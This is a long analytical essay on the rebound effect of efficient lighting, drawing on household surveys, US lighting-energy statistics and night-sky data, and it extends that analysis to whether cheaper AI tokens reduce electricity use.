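Surveys about household bulbs rely on what people remember. Data on a household's total electricity use avoid that weakness, but lighting is a small part of that total and hard to isolate.

Onuma, Matsumoto and Arimura (2018), in *How much household electricity consumption is actually saved*, compared the monthly electricity use of Japanese households in a government survey of 2014–15. They classed the 525 households that used only LEDs in the living room, dining room, kitchen and bedroom as fully converted, while 4,094 had no LEDs in those rooms. Households that mainly used LEDs in the living room consumed more electricity (435 kilowatt-hours a month) than those that mainly used fluorescent lamps there (399), because richer households buy more LEDs and own more appliances. After allowing for income, housing, appliances, region and season, they estimated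 that LEDs had so far cut household electricity use by about 2 per cent and that completing the switch would cut it by a further 7 per cent.

Lighting took about 13.4 per cent of household electricity in Japan in 2009. If LEDs cut that by three quarters, as they do when they replace incandescents, the saving would be 10 per cent of the household total. The estimated saving of about 9 per cent implies little rebound, especially since most Japanese living rooms had fluorescent lamps, and LEDs save less when they replace those. However, households chose whether to buy LEDs. If the buyers were also more careful with electricity in ways the survey missed, some of the estimated saving came from that care rather than from the LEDs.

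Savings were smaller in Southern California, where Chuang, Delmas and Pincetl (2021) analysed the bills of more than 11 million households during subsidy programmes from 2010 to 2015. Lighting upgrades cut electricity use by less than 1 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for pool pumps and 6 per cent for refrigerators. This does not establish a large rebound in lighting, because a subsidy that leads a household to change two or three bulbs can save only a little, and bills do not show how many bulbs it changed or how long they were on.

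Shojaeddini and Gilbert (2020), in *Heterogeneity in the Rebound Effect*, also studied subsidies for efficient lighting, but estimated the effects on hours of light and on electricity separately. Households that take up a subsidy differ from those that don't, so Shojaeddini and Gilbert matched similar households and used awareness of the programme to help isolate its effect. Rebound was larger in lower-income households and smaller homes, but every group in the study saved electricity overall.

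### Homes with little light

The link with income suggests that rebound should be greatest where people have very little light. Joyashree Roy studied this in villages where the government was promoting solar lanterns to households that used kerosene lighting. Roy (2000), in *The rebound effect*, found high rebound in India and attributed it to unmet demand. Economists quote estimates from this work of 50 to 200 per cent. The Congressional Research Service, in *Energy Efficiency and the Rebound Effect*, lists lighting in rural India as "an example of overshoot", meaning backfire.

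Much of this rebound probably came from cooking rather than extra light. In an interview for the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*, Roy explained that villagers also wanted kerosene for cooking and used firewood when they had too little. They could therefore burn the kerosene that a lantern saved in their stoves. This indirect rebound looks smaller if one also counts the firewood that the kerosene replaced, much as with coal and water power in the British mills.

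Aevarsdottir et al. (2017) ran a randomised trial in rural Tanzania with solar lamps that gave up to 160 lumens for several hours on a day's charge, far more than a kerosene lamp. At 160 lumens, one lamp used for four hours a night gives about 234,000 lumen-hours a year. In a household of five this is about 47,000 per person, between the British averages for 1850 and 1900, when the estimated price elasticity was above 1. Demand may therefore be elastic in such homes. However, using a solar lamp for longer takes no extra fuel. The Indian and Tanzanian cases are better evidence about demand for light than about how electricity use changes when efficient bulbs replace inefficient ones.

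### Lighting in the household budget

In *Rebound Effects for Household Energy Services in the UK*, Chitnis, Fouquet and Sorrell (2020) looked for both direct and indirect rebound. They used annual UK data from 1964 to 2015 to model how households divide their spending among lighting, heating, cooking, travel and other things, and how demand for each service responds to its own price and the prices of the others. They measured rebound in carbon emissions, counting only emissions from the energy that households use directly.

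Chitnis and colleagues' main estimate of direct rebound for lighting is 95 per cent, but they also estimate an indirect rebound of minus 41 per cent, which brings the total down to 54 per cent. The indirect rebound is negative mainly because households in their model heat their homes slightly less when light becomes cheaper. Heating produces far more carbon than lighting, so a small reduction cancels much of the effect of the extra light. They found the drop in heating puzzling, because efficient bulbs give off less waste heat and households would be expected to need more heating.

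The totals in the table changed greatly with the details of the model. The first row comes from a 2016 draft that the researchers called provisional.

| Version of the UK model | Direct rebound | Indirect rebound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 draft, data for 1970–2013 | 84% | −84% | 0.25% |
| 2020 paper, main estimate | 95% | −41% | 54% |
| 2020 paper, simpler treatment of habits | 97% | −22% | 75% |
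| 2020 paper, lighting and appliances combined | 83% | −59% | 24% |
| 2020 paper, spending and carbon figures for 1964 | 93% | −57% | 36% |
| 2020 paper, spending and carbon figures for 2015 | 94% | −86% | 7.5% |

Direct rebound looks more stable, though this may be misleading. The equations explain shares of spending, and a constant share means an elasticity of 1, as in Tsao and colleagues' equation. If the estimated effect of price on the shares is small, the estimated rebound will therefore be close to 100 per cent. The own-price elasticities for lighting, refrigeration and washing, entertainment and computing, and cooking all lie between 0.91 and 0.95, although the costs of these services followed very different paths. Chitnis and colleagues acknowledge that such models work poorly for items that make up a small part of the budget, and that the reason for their large estimates is unclear.

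### Why the figures differ so much

The estimates from the German survey and the British history differ partly because the British range of 40 to 80 per cent applies only to small gains in efficiency. The table puts the estimates on one scale by assuming that the cost of light is inversely proportional to efficiency.

| Estimate | What it covers | Price elasticity | Rebound if bulbs become 4.4 times as efficient |
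|---|---|---|---|
| Schleich and colleagues | Replacement bulbs in German homes, 2010–12 | 0.13 | 6% |
| Fouquet and Pearson | All lighting in Britain since 1930 | 0.4–0.8 | 24–67% |
| Chitnis and colleagues | Lighting in UK homes, 1964–2015 | 0.95 | 91% |
| Tsao and colleagues | Many countries over three centuries | 1 | 100% |

The German elasticity could be slightly higher, about 0.17, if calculated by multiplying the average changes in brightness and hours instead of averaging the rebound switch by switch. The long-run British figures are several times larger than either estimate.

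Reporting errors are unlikely to explain the rest. If respondents underestimated their extra hours of lighting, the survey would understate the rebound, but the Japanese figures on electricity use are consistent with the survey. With an elasticity of 0.6, the British estimate for the 2000s, a full conversion would have saved Japanese households about 6 per cent of their electricity, not 9.

The design of the German study matters more because it leaves out new uses of light, such as garden lights, lamps under kitchen cupboards and extra spotlights in a new ceiling. Schleich and colleagues asked about one bulb that replaced another and excluded cases in which a household replaced the whole fitting. They expected cheaper light to encourage new uses, which they called frontier effects. British national data include all of these uses. The equivalent omission for AI would be to count the tokens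 a firm uses for its existing tasks after a price cut and ignore the tasks it takes on because of the cut.

Time matters for the same reason. A household can leave a lamp on for longer as soon as it fits a new bulb, but it adds fittings when it redecorates or moves, and builders and manufacturers take years to change their designs. The British elasticity for the 2000s is based on data going back to the 1950s, which is long enough for all these changes to happen. However, the UK budget model estimates the response within a year and still gives 0.95, so a short period does not always give a low figure. The difference in method between that model and the bulb survey seems to matter at least as much as the difference in time.

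German living rooms were also well lit before the switch to more efficient bulbs. This fits the lower rebound for main bulbs and the higher rebound in poorer American homes and Indian villages. The seventy-year British average includes many homes, workplaces and streets that were much darker at the start than German homes were in 2012.

The German figure is the most useful for estimating what a ban on incandescent bulbs will save in homes that already have enough light. More than 90 per cent of the expected saving should last through the first few years. For forecasts of a rich country's use of light over several decades, the long-run elasticity is the better guide, with a rebound of a quarter to two thirds. Neither estimate is suitable for villages that are getting their first good lamps. The UK model's rebound estimates for total household emissions, including changes in heating and travel,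 range from almost zero to 75 per cent, which is too wide a range to plan with.

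## Total electricity for lighting since LEDs arrived

Household surveys put the rebound from a more efficient bulb at about 6 per cent, while one equation fitted to three centuries of data implies 100 per cent. The switch to LEDs has since tested both estimates on a large scale. LEDs rose from about 1 per cent of the lamps in American homes and commercial buildings in 2010 to 48 per cent in 2020. A group led from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, had forecast the result before the switch began.

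### A forecast in which efficiency makes no difference

Jeff Tsao, Harry Saunders and three colleagues published the forecast in a physics journal in August 2010. Giberson writes in *The Economist: Making Lighting More Efficient Could Increase Energy Use* that The Economist reported the forecast as ten times as much light within 20 years and twice as much energy, provided the real price of electricity stayed the same.

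The forecast uses the constant-share equation, which puts spending on light at 0.72 per cent of GDP. Dividing light use per person, $\varphi$, by the number of lumens that lamps give per watt, $\eta$, gives electricity use per person:

$$\frac{\varphi}{\eta} = \frac{\beta \cdot gdp}{\tfrac{4}{3}\cdot CoE}$$

Here $\beta$ is the constant share, $gdp$ is output per person, $CoE$ is the price of electricity, and the factor of 4/3 allows for bulbs and fittings. Lumens per watt cancel out, so electricity use depends only on income and the price of electricity.

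Both headline numbers came from this model. The group assumed that the world's lamps would average 268 lumens per watt in 2030, against 48 in 2005, which gives 5.6 times as much light from the same electricity. Economic growth roughly doubles the electricity, so the total amount of light rises about 11-fold. The model produces this doubling whether people buy LEDs or other lamps. In their 2008 draft, Tsao and colleagues had extended the calculation to 2050 for three mixes of lamps and got 7,100 terawatt-hours (TWh) each time.

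In a letter to The Economist, the group objected that the magazine should have compared futures with and without LEDs, instead of comparing the present with a future that had them. On that comparison, LEDs would give people three times as much light, and a 12 per cent rise in electricity prices would bring energy use below the level without LEDs. Evan Mills, an energy scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reproduced the letter in *Efficiency lives* but also rejected the extrapolation, arguing that it projected growth from the age of whale-oil lamps onto countries that already had plenty of light. CFLs had taken about a quarter of US bulb sales in a decade, with no visible change in the number of bulbs sold or in how brightly people wanted to light their rooms.

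The forecasters had doubts of their own. They called it "highly uncertain" whether the historical trend would continue, and their 2008 draft included an alternative in which demand has a ceiling:

$$\varphi = \varphi_{sat}\left(1 - e^{-x}\right), \qquad x = \frac{\beta \cdot gdp}{CoL \cdot \varphi_{sat}}$$

The ceiling, $\varphi_{sat}$, is the most light a person would ever use, $CoL$ is the cost of light, and $x$ is the use that the original equation predicts, as a fraction of the ceiling. The price elasticity on this curve is $x/(e^x - 1)$. It is 0.95 when $x$ is 0.1, 0.58 when $x$ is 1 and 0.16 when $x$ is 3. A country could therefore follow the historical line for centuries and then fall below it within a few decades.

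Tsao said that no one had produced a gold standard for how much light is enough, Singer reported in *LEDs promise brighter future, not necessarily greener*. In *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Tsao, Saunders and colleagues (2010) thought the constant share would probably continue in poorer countries and might continue in rich ones. If light use levelled off instead, LEDs would help to cut carbon emissions.

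### Lighting electricity in the United States

The US Department of Energy has published four estimates of the country's lighting electricity use, for 2001, 2010, 2015 and 2020. Its contractors estimate how many lamps of each type there are, how many watts each draws and how long it is on, and multiply the three. *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization* (Lee, Donnelly and Phillips, 2024) gives comparable figures for 2010, 2015 and 2020.

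| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDs as a share of installed lamps | 1% | 8% | 48% |
| Electricity for lighting homes (TWh) | 175 | 149 | 76 |
| Electricity for lighting commercial buildings (TWh) | 349 | 237 | 168 |
| Both together (TWh) | 524 | 386 | 244 |
| Watts per lamp, homes | 46 | 38 | 22 |
| Watts per lamp, commercial buildings | 42 | 36 | 27 |
| Hours a day per lamp, homes | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
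| Hours a day per lamp, commercial buildings | 11.2 | 8.9 | 10.1 |

Electricity for lighting these buildings fell by 53 per cent in ten years. Over the same period, US output grew by nearly a fifth and the real price of electricity did not rise, so the equation behind the 2010 forecast predicts a rise of nearly a fifth. In the data Tsao and colleagues used to fit that equation, the United States used more light per person than anywhere else.

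The 2020 edition gives no total for lumen-hours, but the electricity figures allow a rough estimate for homes. Incandescent bulbs used 78 per cent of home lighting electricity in 2010 and produced 49 per cent of the light, according to ACEEE (2016), an American research group that promotes energy efficiency. If those bulbs gave 13 lumens per watt, all home lamps together produced about 3,600 trillion lumen-hours that year. The estimate for 2020 is 3,300 to 3,700 trillion, assuming typical efficiencies for each type of lamp and 70 to 100 lumens per watt for LEDs. Americans seem to have lit their homes about as much in 2020 as in 2010, using less than half the electricity.

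However, this method would miss any rebound from people leaving LEDs on for longer. Lee and colleagues found no up-to-date measurements of how long people leave their lights on at home, so their 2020 figures rely on a study from 2012. Longer use could have reduced the saving but is very unlikely to have eliminated it, because the average lamp would have to be on for 3.7 hours a day instead of 1.6 for homes to use as much electricity as in 2010.

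The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, makes its own estimates from surveys of buildings, and they agree fairly well. Homes used 81 TWh for lighting in 2020, according to EIA's *How much electricity is used for lighting in the United States?* Commercial buildings used 352 TWh in 1995, according to EIA's *Lighting in Residential and Commercial Buildings (1993 and 1995 Data)*, and 208 TWh in 2018, according to EIA's *Electricity consumption (in kilowatthours [kWh]) by end use, 2018*. The longer series for homes is less reliable. It rises from 91 TWh in 1993 to about 202 TWh in 2010, probably partly because of changes in method.

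Light use per person had levelled off before LEDs arrived. Tsao and colleagues estimated that Americans used about 38,000 trillion lumen-hours of electric light in 2001. LightNOW's *DOE Report Characterizes Lighting Market* (2012) reports that the country used 700 TWh for lighting across all sectors in 2010, at an average of 58 lumens per watt, which works out to about 41,000 trillion lumen-hours. That is a rise of 6 per cent, or about 15 per cent if lamps in 2001 averaged 45 lumens per watt, as LightNOW reports, instead of the 49 that Tsao and colleagues used. The population grew by about 8 per cent over the same period.

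### Bans, fluorescent lamps and floor area

LEDs caused only part of the fall in electricity use. In 2015, when LEDs made up only 7 per cent of their lamps, homes were already using 26 TWh less for lighting than in 2010. Most of that early saving must have come from CFLs and halogen bulbs replacing ordinary incandescents. The same thing had happened in the European Union, where electricity use for home lighting fell from 84 TWh in 2007 to 79.8 TWh in 2009, according to figures that Schleich and colleagues cite.

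Regulation accelerated the change. ACEEE reports that standard incandescents fell from nearly 75 per cent of US sales of pear-shaped bulbs in 2011 to 8 per cent in late 2015, as federal efficiency standards took effect. The standards made people buy efficient bulbs sooner than they would have chosen to, but did not stop them from lighting more rooms or leaving lamps on. They therefore help to explain why electricity use fell so fast, but not why people used so little extra light once it became cheap.

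In shops and offices, LEDs mainly replaced fluorescent tubes, which were already efficient, so watts per lamp fell by 36 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in homes. The number of lamps also fell, from 2.07 billion to 1.64 billion, although commercial floor space grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. One LED fitting can replace several tubes, so fewer lamps need not mean less light. Part of the drop may come from sampling, since the 2020 survey covered fewer buildings than the one before. Average hours of use fell from 11.2 to 8.9, then rose to 10.1. Errors as large as those changes could shift the commercial total by a fifth, which is less than its fall of half.

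Timers, sensors and dimmers counteract rebound by cutting light that nobody uses. Lee and colleagues found them on 30 per cent of commercial lamps and 11 per cent of lamps in homes. They estimate that dimmers and other controls that lower wattage save 6 TWh. Occupancy sensors and timers reduce the hours lamps are on, so their effect is already included in the main series.

### The world total

Tsao and colleagues estimated that the world used 2,700 TWh for lighting in 2005, including small amounts for vehicles and kerosene lamps. If use had been rising steadily towards twice that level in 2030, it would have reached about 4,600 TWh in 2024. The International Energy Agency's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at about 2,200 TWh for buildings and outdoor lighting. Estimates that include industry run from 2,500 to 3,500 TWh. World lighting electricity has therefore either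 fallen slightly since 2005 or risen by up to 30 per cent. The constant-share equation could fit those totals only if the real price of electricity were now 30 to 80 per cent higher than in 2005.

Light use is also far from the forecast tenfold rise. If every lamp in the world gave 100 lumens per watt, the average for LEDs now on sale, 3,500 TWh would produce 2.7 times as much light as people used in 2005. Part of the gap is due to lamp efficiency, since the forecast was based on 268 lumens per watt for all lamps in 2030 and the best products now reach about 230. That part is not evidence of how people respond to cheaper light.

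According to the IEA, floor area worldwide grew by more than 20 per cent over the past decade, while electricity for lighting buildings stayed roughly level. The agency estimates that if lamps had stayed as they were, homes would now use over 500 TWh more and service-sector buildings about 800 TWh more. Together, these increases would put electricity use for indoor lighting about 70 per cent above its actual level.

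This estimate is based on how much electricity the old lamps would need to produce the light people use today. But with the old lamps, light would have cost more and people would have used less of it. If the price elasticity were 1, they would have used so much less light that electricity use would be the same as today, and the true saving would be zero. If it were 0.5, indoor electricity use without the better lamps would be 30 per cent higher than today, rather than the estimated 70 per cent.

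A rough calculation gives the price elasticity of demand for light. Electricity use stayed level while lamps became 1.7 times as efficient, so people used 1.7 times as much light. Over the same decade, population grew by about 11 per cent and income per person by roughly a fifth. If light use rises in proportion to income, this growth explains a third more light, and cheaper light would explain the rest if the price elasticity were about 0.46. With the income elasticity of 0.3 estimated for Britain in the 2000s, the price elasticity is 0.70. Direct rebound would then be 40 to 65 per cent. This assumes that the cost of light fell in step with lamp efficiency, and it attributes to price some growth that came from new power connections in poor countries. Even so, both price elasticities fall within the range of 0.4 to 0.8 that Fouquet and Pearson estimated for Britain since 1930.

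The world total has stayed level, but trends differ between countries. American homes and commercial buildings cut their lighting electricity by 142 TWh between 2015 and 2020, so use in other countries must have risen by roughly that amount. The IEA reports that China and India now lead the world in LED adoption, with market shares above 85 and 75 per cent. In India, the government's bulk purchases lowered the price of LEDs and replaced old lamps across the country. These market shares reflect how quickly people changed lamps but don't measure how much more light they then used.

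### Light at night

Satellite measurements and stargazers' observations both show an increase in outdoor light. *Artificially Lit Surface of Earth at Night Increasing in Radiance and Extent* (Christopher Kyba and colleagues, 2017) reports data from a satellite sensor designed to measure night lights. Between 2012 and 2016, the Earth's lit area and the brightness of places already lit each grew by 2.2 per cent a year. Total light output measured from space grew by 1.8 per cent a year. Kyba and colleagues argued that this did not fit a worldwide fall in the energy used for outdoor lighting.

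The sensor measures light, however, not electricity use, which also depends on how efficient the lamps are. If the average outdoor lamp had become 1.8 per cent more efficient each year, total electricity use would have stayed level despite the measured growth in light. The light measurements are also uncertain because the sensor does not detect wavelengths below 500 nanometres, where white LEDs emit part of their light and the old orange sodium lamps emit very little. When a city replaces sodium street lamps with equally bright LEDs, the measured light falls. The satellite also passes over after midnight, when many signs, shop windows and house lights are off.

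Alejandro Sánchez de Miguel and colleagues (2021) tried to correct for the blue light that satellites miss. They found that the light satellites can detect grew by at least 49 per cent between 1992 and 2017, and estimated that the true increase could be as high as 270 per cent. Because this range is so wide, satellite data are a poor basis for estimating electricity use.

Observers on the ground report much faster growth. Kyba and colleagues (2023), in *Citizen Scientists Report Global Rapid Reductions in the Visibility of Stars*, analysed more than 51,000 reports from 2011 to 2022, in which volunteers compared the sky above them with star charts. The sky brightened by an average of 9.6 per cent a year, which would make it about 2.7 times as bright over the eleven years. The rate was 6.5 per cent in Europe and 10.4 per cent in North America, but satellites measured a slight decline at the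 same locations on both continents.

The sky could have brightened that much without lamps emitting 2.7 times as many lumens. The atmosphere scatters blue light more than orange, and eyes adapted to the dark are more sensitive to it, so white LEDs brighten the sky more than sodium lamps of equal output. Light that shines sideways from signs and building fronts also travels farther through the air than light pointed at the ground. Most volunteers were in Europe and North America, so the figures are weak evidence for trends in Africa or Asia, where outdoor lighting is probably growing fastest.

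In 2024, 44.2 million US homes left at least one outdoor LED on all night, and 11.3 million left on an incandescent or halogen bulb, according to EIA's *Lighting in U.S. homes, by housing unit type, 2024* (2026). If each home had one bulb of about 800 lumens that burned for 12 hours a night, at 10 watts for an LED and 60 for an incandescent, the LEDs would give about four times as much light in total as the older bulbs but use less electricity, 1.9 TWh a year compared with 3.0 TWh.

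Nobody knows with much confidence how much electricity outdoor lighting uses, even in the United States. The Department of Energy put total lighting use in 2010 at 700 TWh, including 118 TWh outdoors and 58 TWh in industry. For 2015, its *DOE Publishes 2015 Lighting Market Characterization* gives a total of 641 TWh. Subtracting homes and commercial buildings leaves 255 TWh for outdoor and industrial lighting, 45 per cent more than in 2010. LEDs had their highest share outdoors, at 23 per cent, according to Buildings' *US DOE publishes Lighting Market Characterization documenting SSL march*. A more complete count in 2015 is a likelier explanation for the increase than backfire, which would have required the number of lamps or their hours to rise by well over half in five years. The 2020 edition left out both sectors, so it can't show which explanation is right.

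Street lamps are the best-documented part of outdoor lighting, but they may produce only a small part of the light. Kyba and colleagues (2020) measured their share in Tucson, Arizona, where the city changed the output of its street lamps over ten nights while a satellite recorded the light. The street lamps produced only 13 per cent of the light visible from space after midnight. Car parks, signs, sports grounds and private buildings presumably account for most of the rest, and most of these have many separate owners who do not report their electricity use for lighting.

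The missing data could change estimates for outdoor lighting far more than the total for all lighting. The IEA's figures imply that lighting inside buildings uses about 1,860 of its 2,200 TWh total, leaving roughly 350 TWh for outdoor lighting. Even if outdoor use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would add only 7 TWh annually.

### The 2014 argument over backfire

In October 2014, three physicists won the Nobel Prize for the blue light-emitting diode, which made white LED lamps possible. At the award, a Swedish physicist said that LEDs could cut lighting's share of the world's electricity from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, a figure that NRDC's *Efficiency Really Works* quotes. A day later, Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus, founders of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, replied in the New York Times. Their article concluded that LEDs were unlikely to play a significant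 role in cutting global energy use or carbon emissions, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Welcome New York Times Readers* (2014). They noted that better lamps had been accompanied by greater use of light and energy for two centuries, and warned that efficiency might backfire.

Azevedo, Gillingham and colleagues, in *Is Energy Efficiency a Good Thing Even with Rebound?*, made two objections. First, the spread of lights does not prove that efficiency caused it, because the world is far richer than in 1850 and people with modern incomes might have installed lights across the planet anyway. Second, Shellenberger and Nordhaus had cited estimates that rebound could exceed 50 per cent and then moved straight on to backfire, but the reviews the economists cited put rebound between zero and 60 per cent, with 20 to 45 per cent typical for household measures in rich countries. The economists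 described the evidence for backfire as weak. They also held that rebound is a benefit, since people get more of something they want, and that cutting emissions takes a carbon price as well as better lamps.

Greentech Media's *In Defense of LEDs* examined the data behind the claim of 100 per cent rebound. In the modern observations, spending on light ranged from 0.32 per cent of GDP in Britain to 1.17 per cent among people without mains electricity. If the poorest spend the largest share, they may spend some of their savings on food or housing instead of more light. *In Defense of LEDs* also pointed out that carbon dioxide accumulates, so savings during the first decades count even if rebound later erodes them.

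The two sides agreed on more than their exchange suggested. In *LEDs meet the locavore*, Wagner, one of the economists who had replied, conceded that the Nobel committee's 4 per cent figure ignored rebound and that Shellenberger and Nordhaus were right to point it out. Wagner and Gillingham (2014) wrote in *LEDs, Energy Efficiency and Consumption* that people in rich countries can use only so much light, but that cheaper light would help billions in poorer ones. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lighting, Electricity, Steel* made much the same division, arguing that backfire is a distinct possibility in industrialising economies but not claiming that it happens everywhere.

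Saunders's emphasis also shifted. In 2010, Saunders wrote in *Why Energy Efficiency May Not Decrease Energy Consumption* that more efficient lighting would increase energy use. In *Rebound effects for lighting* (2012), Saunders and Tsao stood by the historical finding of 100 per cent rebound, but complained that some readers took it to mean that efficiency was counterproductive. They argued for "vigorously promoting" better lamps. This is compatible with their finding because, on their account, the benefit of a better lamp is more light for the same energy.

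The record since 2010 supports the economists on rich countries. Lighting in American homes and commercial buildings uses less than half the electricity it did in 2010, which could not have happened if the rebound had been 100 per cent or more. Shellenberger and Nordhaus came closer to the global saving than the Swedish figure did. At the elasticities of 0.46 to 0.70 estimated above, the past decade's improvements in lamps save 320 to 620 TWh a year indoors, or 1 to 2 per cent of the world's electricity. Lighting's share of the world's electricity has fallen much further, from about 16 per cent in 2005 to between 9 and 13 per cent, but mostly because other uses grew. If lighting had kept using as much electricity as in 2005, its share would still have dropped to about 10 per cent.

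Poorer countries have no series like the American one, and the best evidence predates LEDs. According to figures that Tsao and colleagues collected, the average person in China used 2.7 million lumen-hours of light in 1993 and 13.4 million in 2005. Lamps became 2.3 times as efficient and light became 2.8 times cheaper, yet electricity for lighting doubled per person. Income per person also rose 2.4-fold. If light use rises in proportion to income, better lamps and cheaper electricity left electricity use for lighting about a tenth lower than it would otherwise have been. If the income elasticity of light use was below about 0.86, they increased it, an outcome called backfire. British estimates of the elasticity at similar incomes were 1 or more, which favours a small saving, but Tsao and colleagues considered the Chinese data among the least accurate they had.

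## Whether a cheaper token uses less electricity

An LED makes light cheaper by using less electricity, and electricity accounts for three quarters of the cost of light in Tsao and colleagues' model. Electricity is a much smaller share of the cost of a token, so a seller can cut a token's price severalfold without changing how much electricity it uses.

### What a token's price pays for

A seller of tokens pays for chips and the buildings that house them, for electricity, and for staff and maintenance. It then adds a markup to cover research, the training of new models and profit. For a group of chips working together, the price per token is

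$$p = \frac{K + cW}{N}\,(1 + m)$$

where $K$ is the hourly cost of the chips, buildings and upkeep, $W$ is the power they draw in kilowatts (including cooling), $c$ is the price of a kilowatt-hour, $N$ is the number of tokens they process in an hour and $m$ is the markup. The electricity per token is $W/N$. A fall in $K$, $c$ or $m$ lowers the price but not the electricity.

No direct estimate of electricity's share of a large seller's costs is available, but the cost of a data centre gives a rough one. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Roodman and Bye's estimate. Spreading the $38 billion over five years gives $7.6 billion a year, for a total of $8.5 billion a year. One gigawatt drawn all year is 8.8 terawatt-hours, which costs about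 $0.6 billion at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, or about 7% of the total.

Electricity is then about 7 per cent of the yearly cost. If the owner also pays 10 per cent interest on the capital, the share drops below 6 per cent. If the equipment lasts eight years instead of five, with no interest, the share rises to about 11 per cent. If the markup doubles the price, electricity is 3 or 4 per cent of what buyers pay.

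The table applies the formula to four changes, starting each time from these yearly costs and a markup of 100 per cent.

| Change | Price falls by a factor of | Electricity per token falls by a factor of | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chips process twice as many tokens at the same power | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chips and buildings cost half as much | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| The seller gives up its markup | 2 | 1 | 0 |
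| Chips draw half the power at the same speed | 1.04 | 2 | 19 |

The first change is the most like switching to an LED. The last change saves as much electricity as the first but lowers the price by only 4 per cent, so buyers would hardly notice and backfire is practically impossible.

Sellers mostly save electricity as a by-product of saving chip time, which costs more. Some also have a direct reason to save it. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*, a guide to its inference benchmarks, notes that power is often a tighter limit on new data centres than capital. Where power is the tighter limit, a seller that gets more tokens from each joule can serve more customers through the same grid connection.

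### Causes of cheaper tokens

Smaller models cut both price and electricity. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers set during training, and a larger model generally does more arithmetic for each token. In May 2025, MIT Technology Review published measurements it made with ML.ENERGY, an academic benchmarking project. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters used 57 joules of chip energy per response, and one with 405 billion used 3,353 joules, 59 times as much. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate larger ones.

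Sparse architectures have a similar effect. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Serving many requests together in a batch spreads a chip's power over more tokens. Caching saves work by storing the results for text the model has already processed. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and resend the same instructions and history at each one.

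Better chips also cut electricity per token, but by how much depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on links between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

Four other causes lower a token's price but not its electricity use: a thinner markup, cheaper capital, cheaper electricity, and investors who cover a seller's losses. The price gap between open and closed models suggests that markups can be large. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters, while only the developer and its partners can sell a closed one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds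 of models, and on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Some closed models may use more electricity because they are larger or run faster, but a tenfold difference at the same score would be surprising.

In 2026 the price of tokens fell while the price of renting AI chips rose (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Since $p$ fell although $K$ rose, either chips were processing many more tokens an hour or markups had shrunk. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) likewise described tokens as starting to be priced like a commodity such as salt or wheat. The cheaper models probably lowered electricity use per token, because many of them are smaller, but a price war does not.

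### Prices at a fixed benchmark score

Most estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper track the lowest price at which any model reaches a given test score. Roodman and Bye did this for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games, 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, and 13-fold overall. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report behind the estimate, gives this rate for 2023 onwards.

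The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall comes from a shrinking markup.

In an earlier and far less precise estimate, Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given model's performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the model. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI doubted whether they would last. These prices were per million tokens, so they did not account for how many tokens each model needed.

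Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. When the researchers included every model instead of only the cheapest at each score, the rates were nearly half as large.

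Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of technology on prices from the effect of competition. Because many companies can sell the same open model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They divided the falling price of chips out of the price trend for open models and attributed the remaining threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Closed models became cheaper slightly faster than open ones. In the middle range of GPQA scores, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while that of open models did not, which they took as a sign of competition.

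OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a fall in the same range, with the company's Luna model costing about 6 per cent as much per task as comparable leading models a year earlier, a 17-fold drop.

### The average price that buyers pay

Buyers benefit from these price falls only if they switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, and many move to a better model instead. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, even though the leading models of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper. Sellers of closed models usually kept the launch price while a model was on sale and charged about the same for its successor. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 per cent of weeks and open models in 10.5 per cent. Open models never accounted for more than 30 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter,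 despite their lower prices.

Some leading models became more expensive in 2026. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4. In July it released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, one of which, Terra, matched GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). GPT-5.5's performance had become available at GPT-5.4's price within months, but buyers who wanted the strongest model still paid the higher price. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of GPT-5.5's price increase covered extra computation, so the doubled price is weak evidence about its electricity use.

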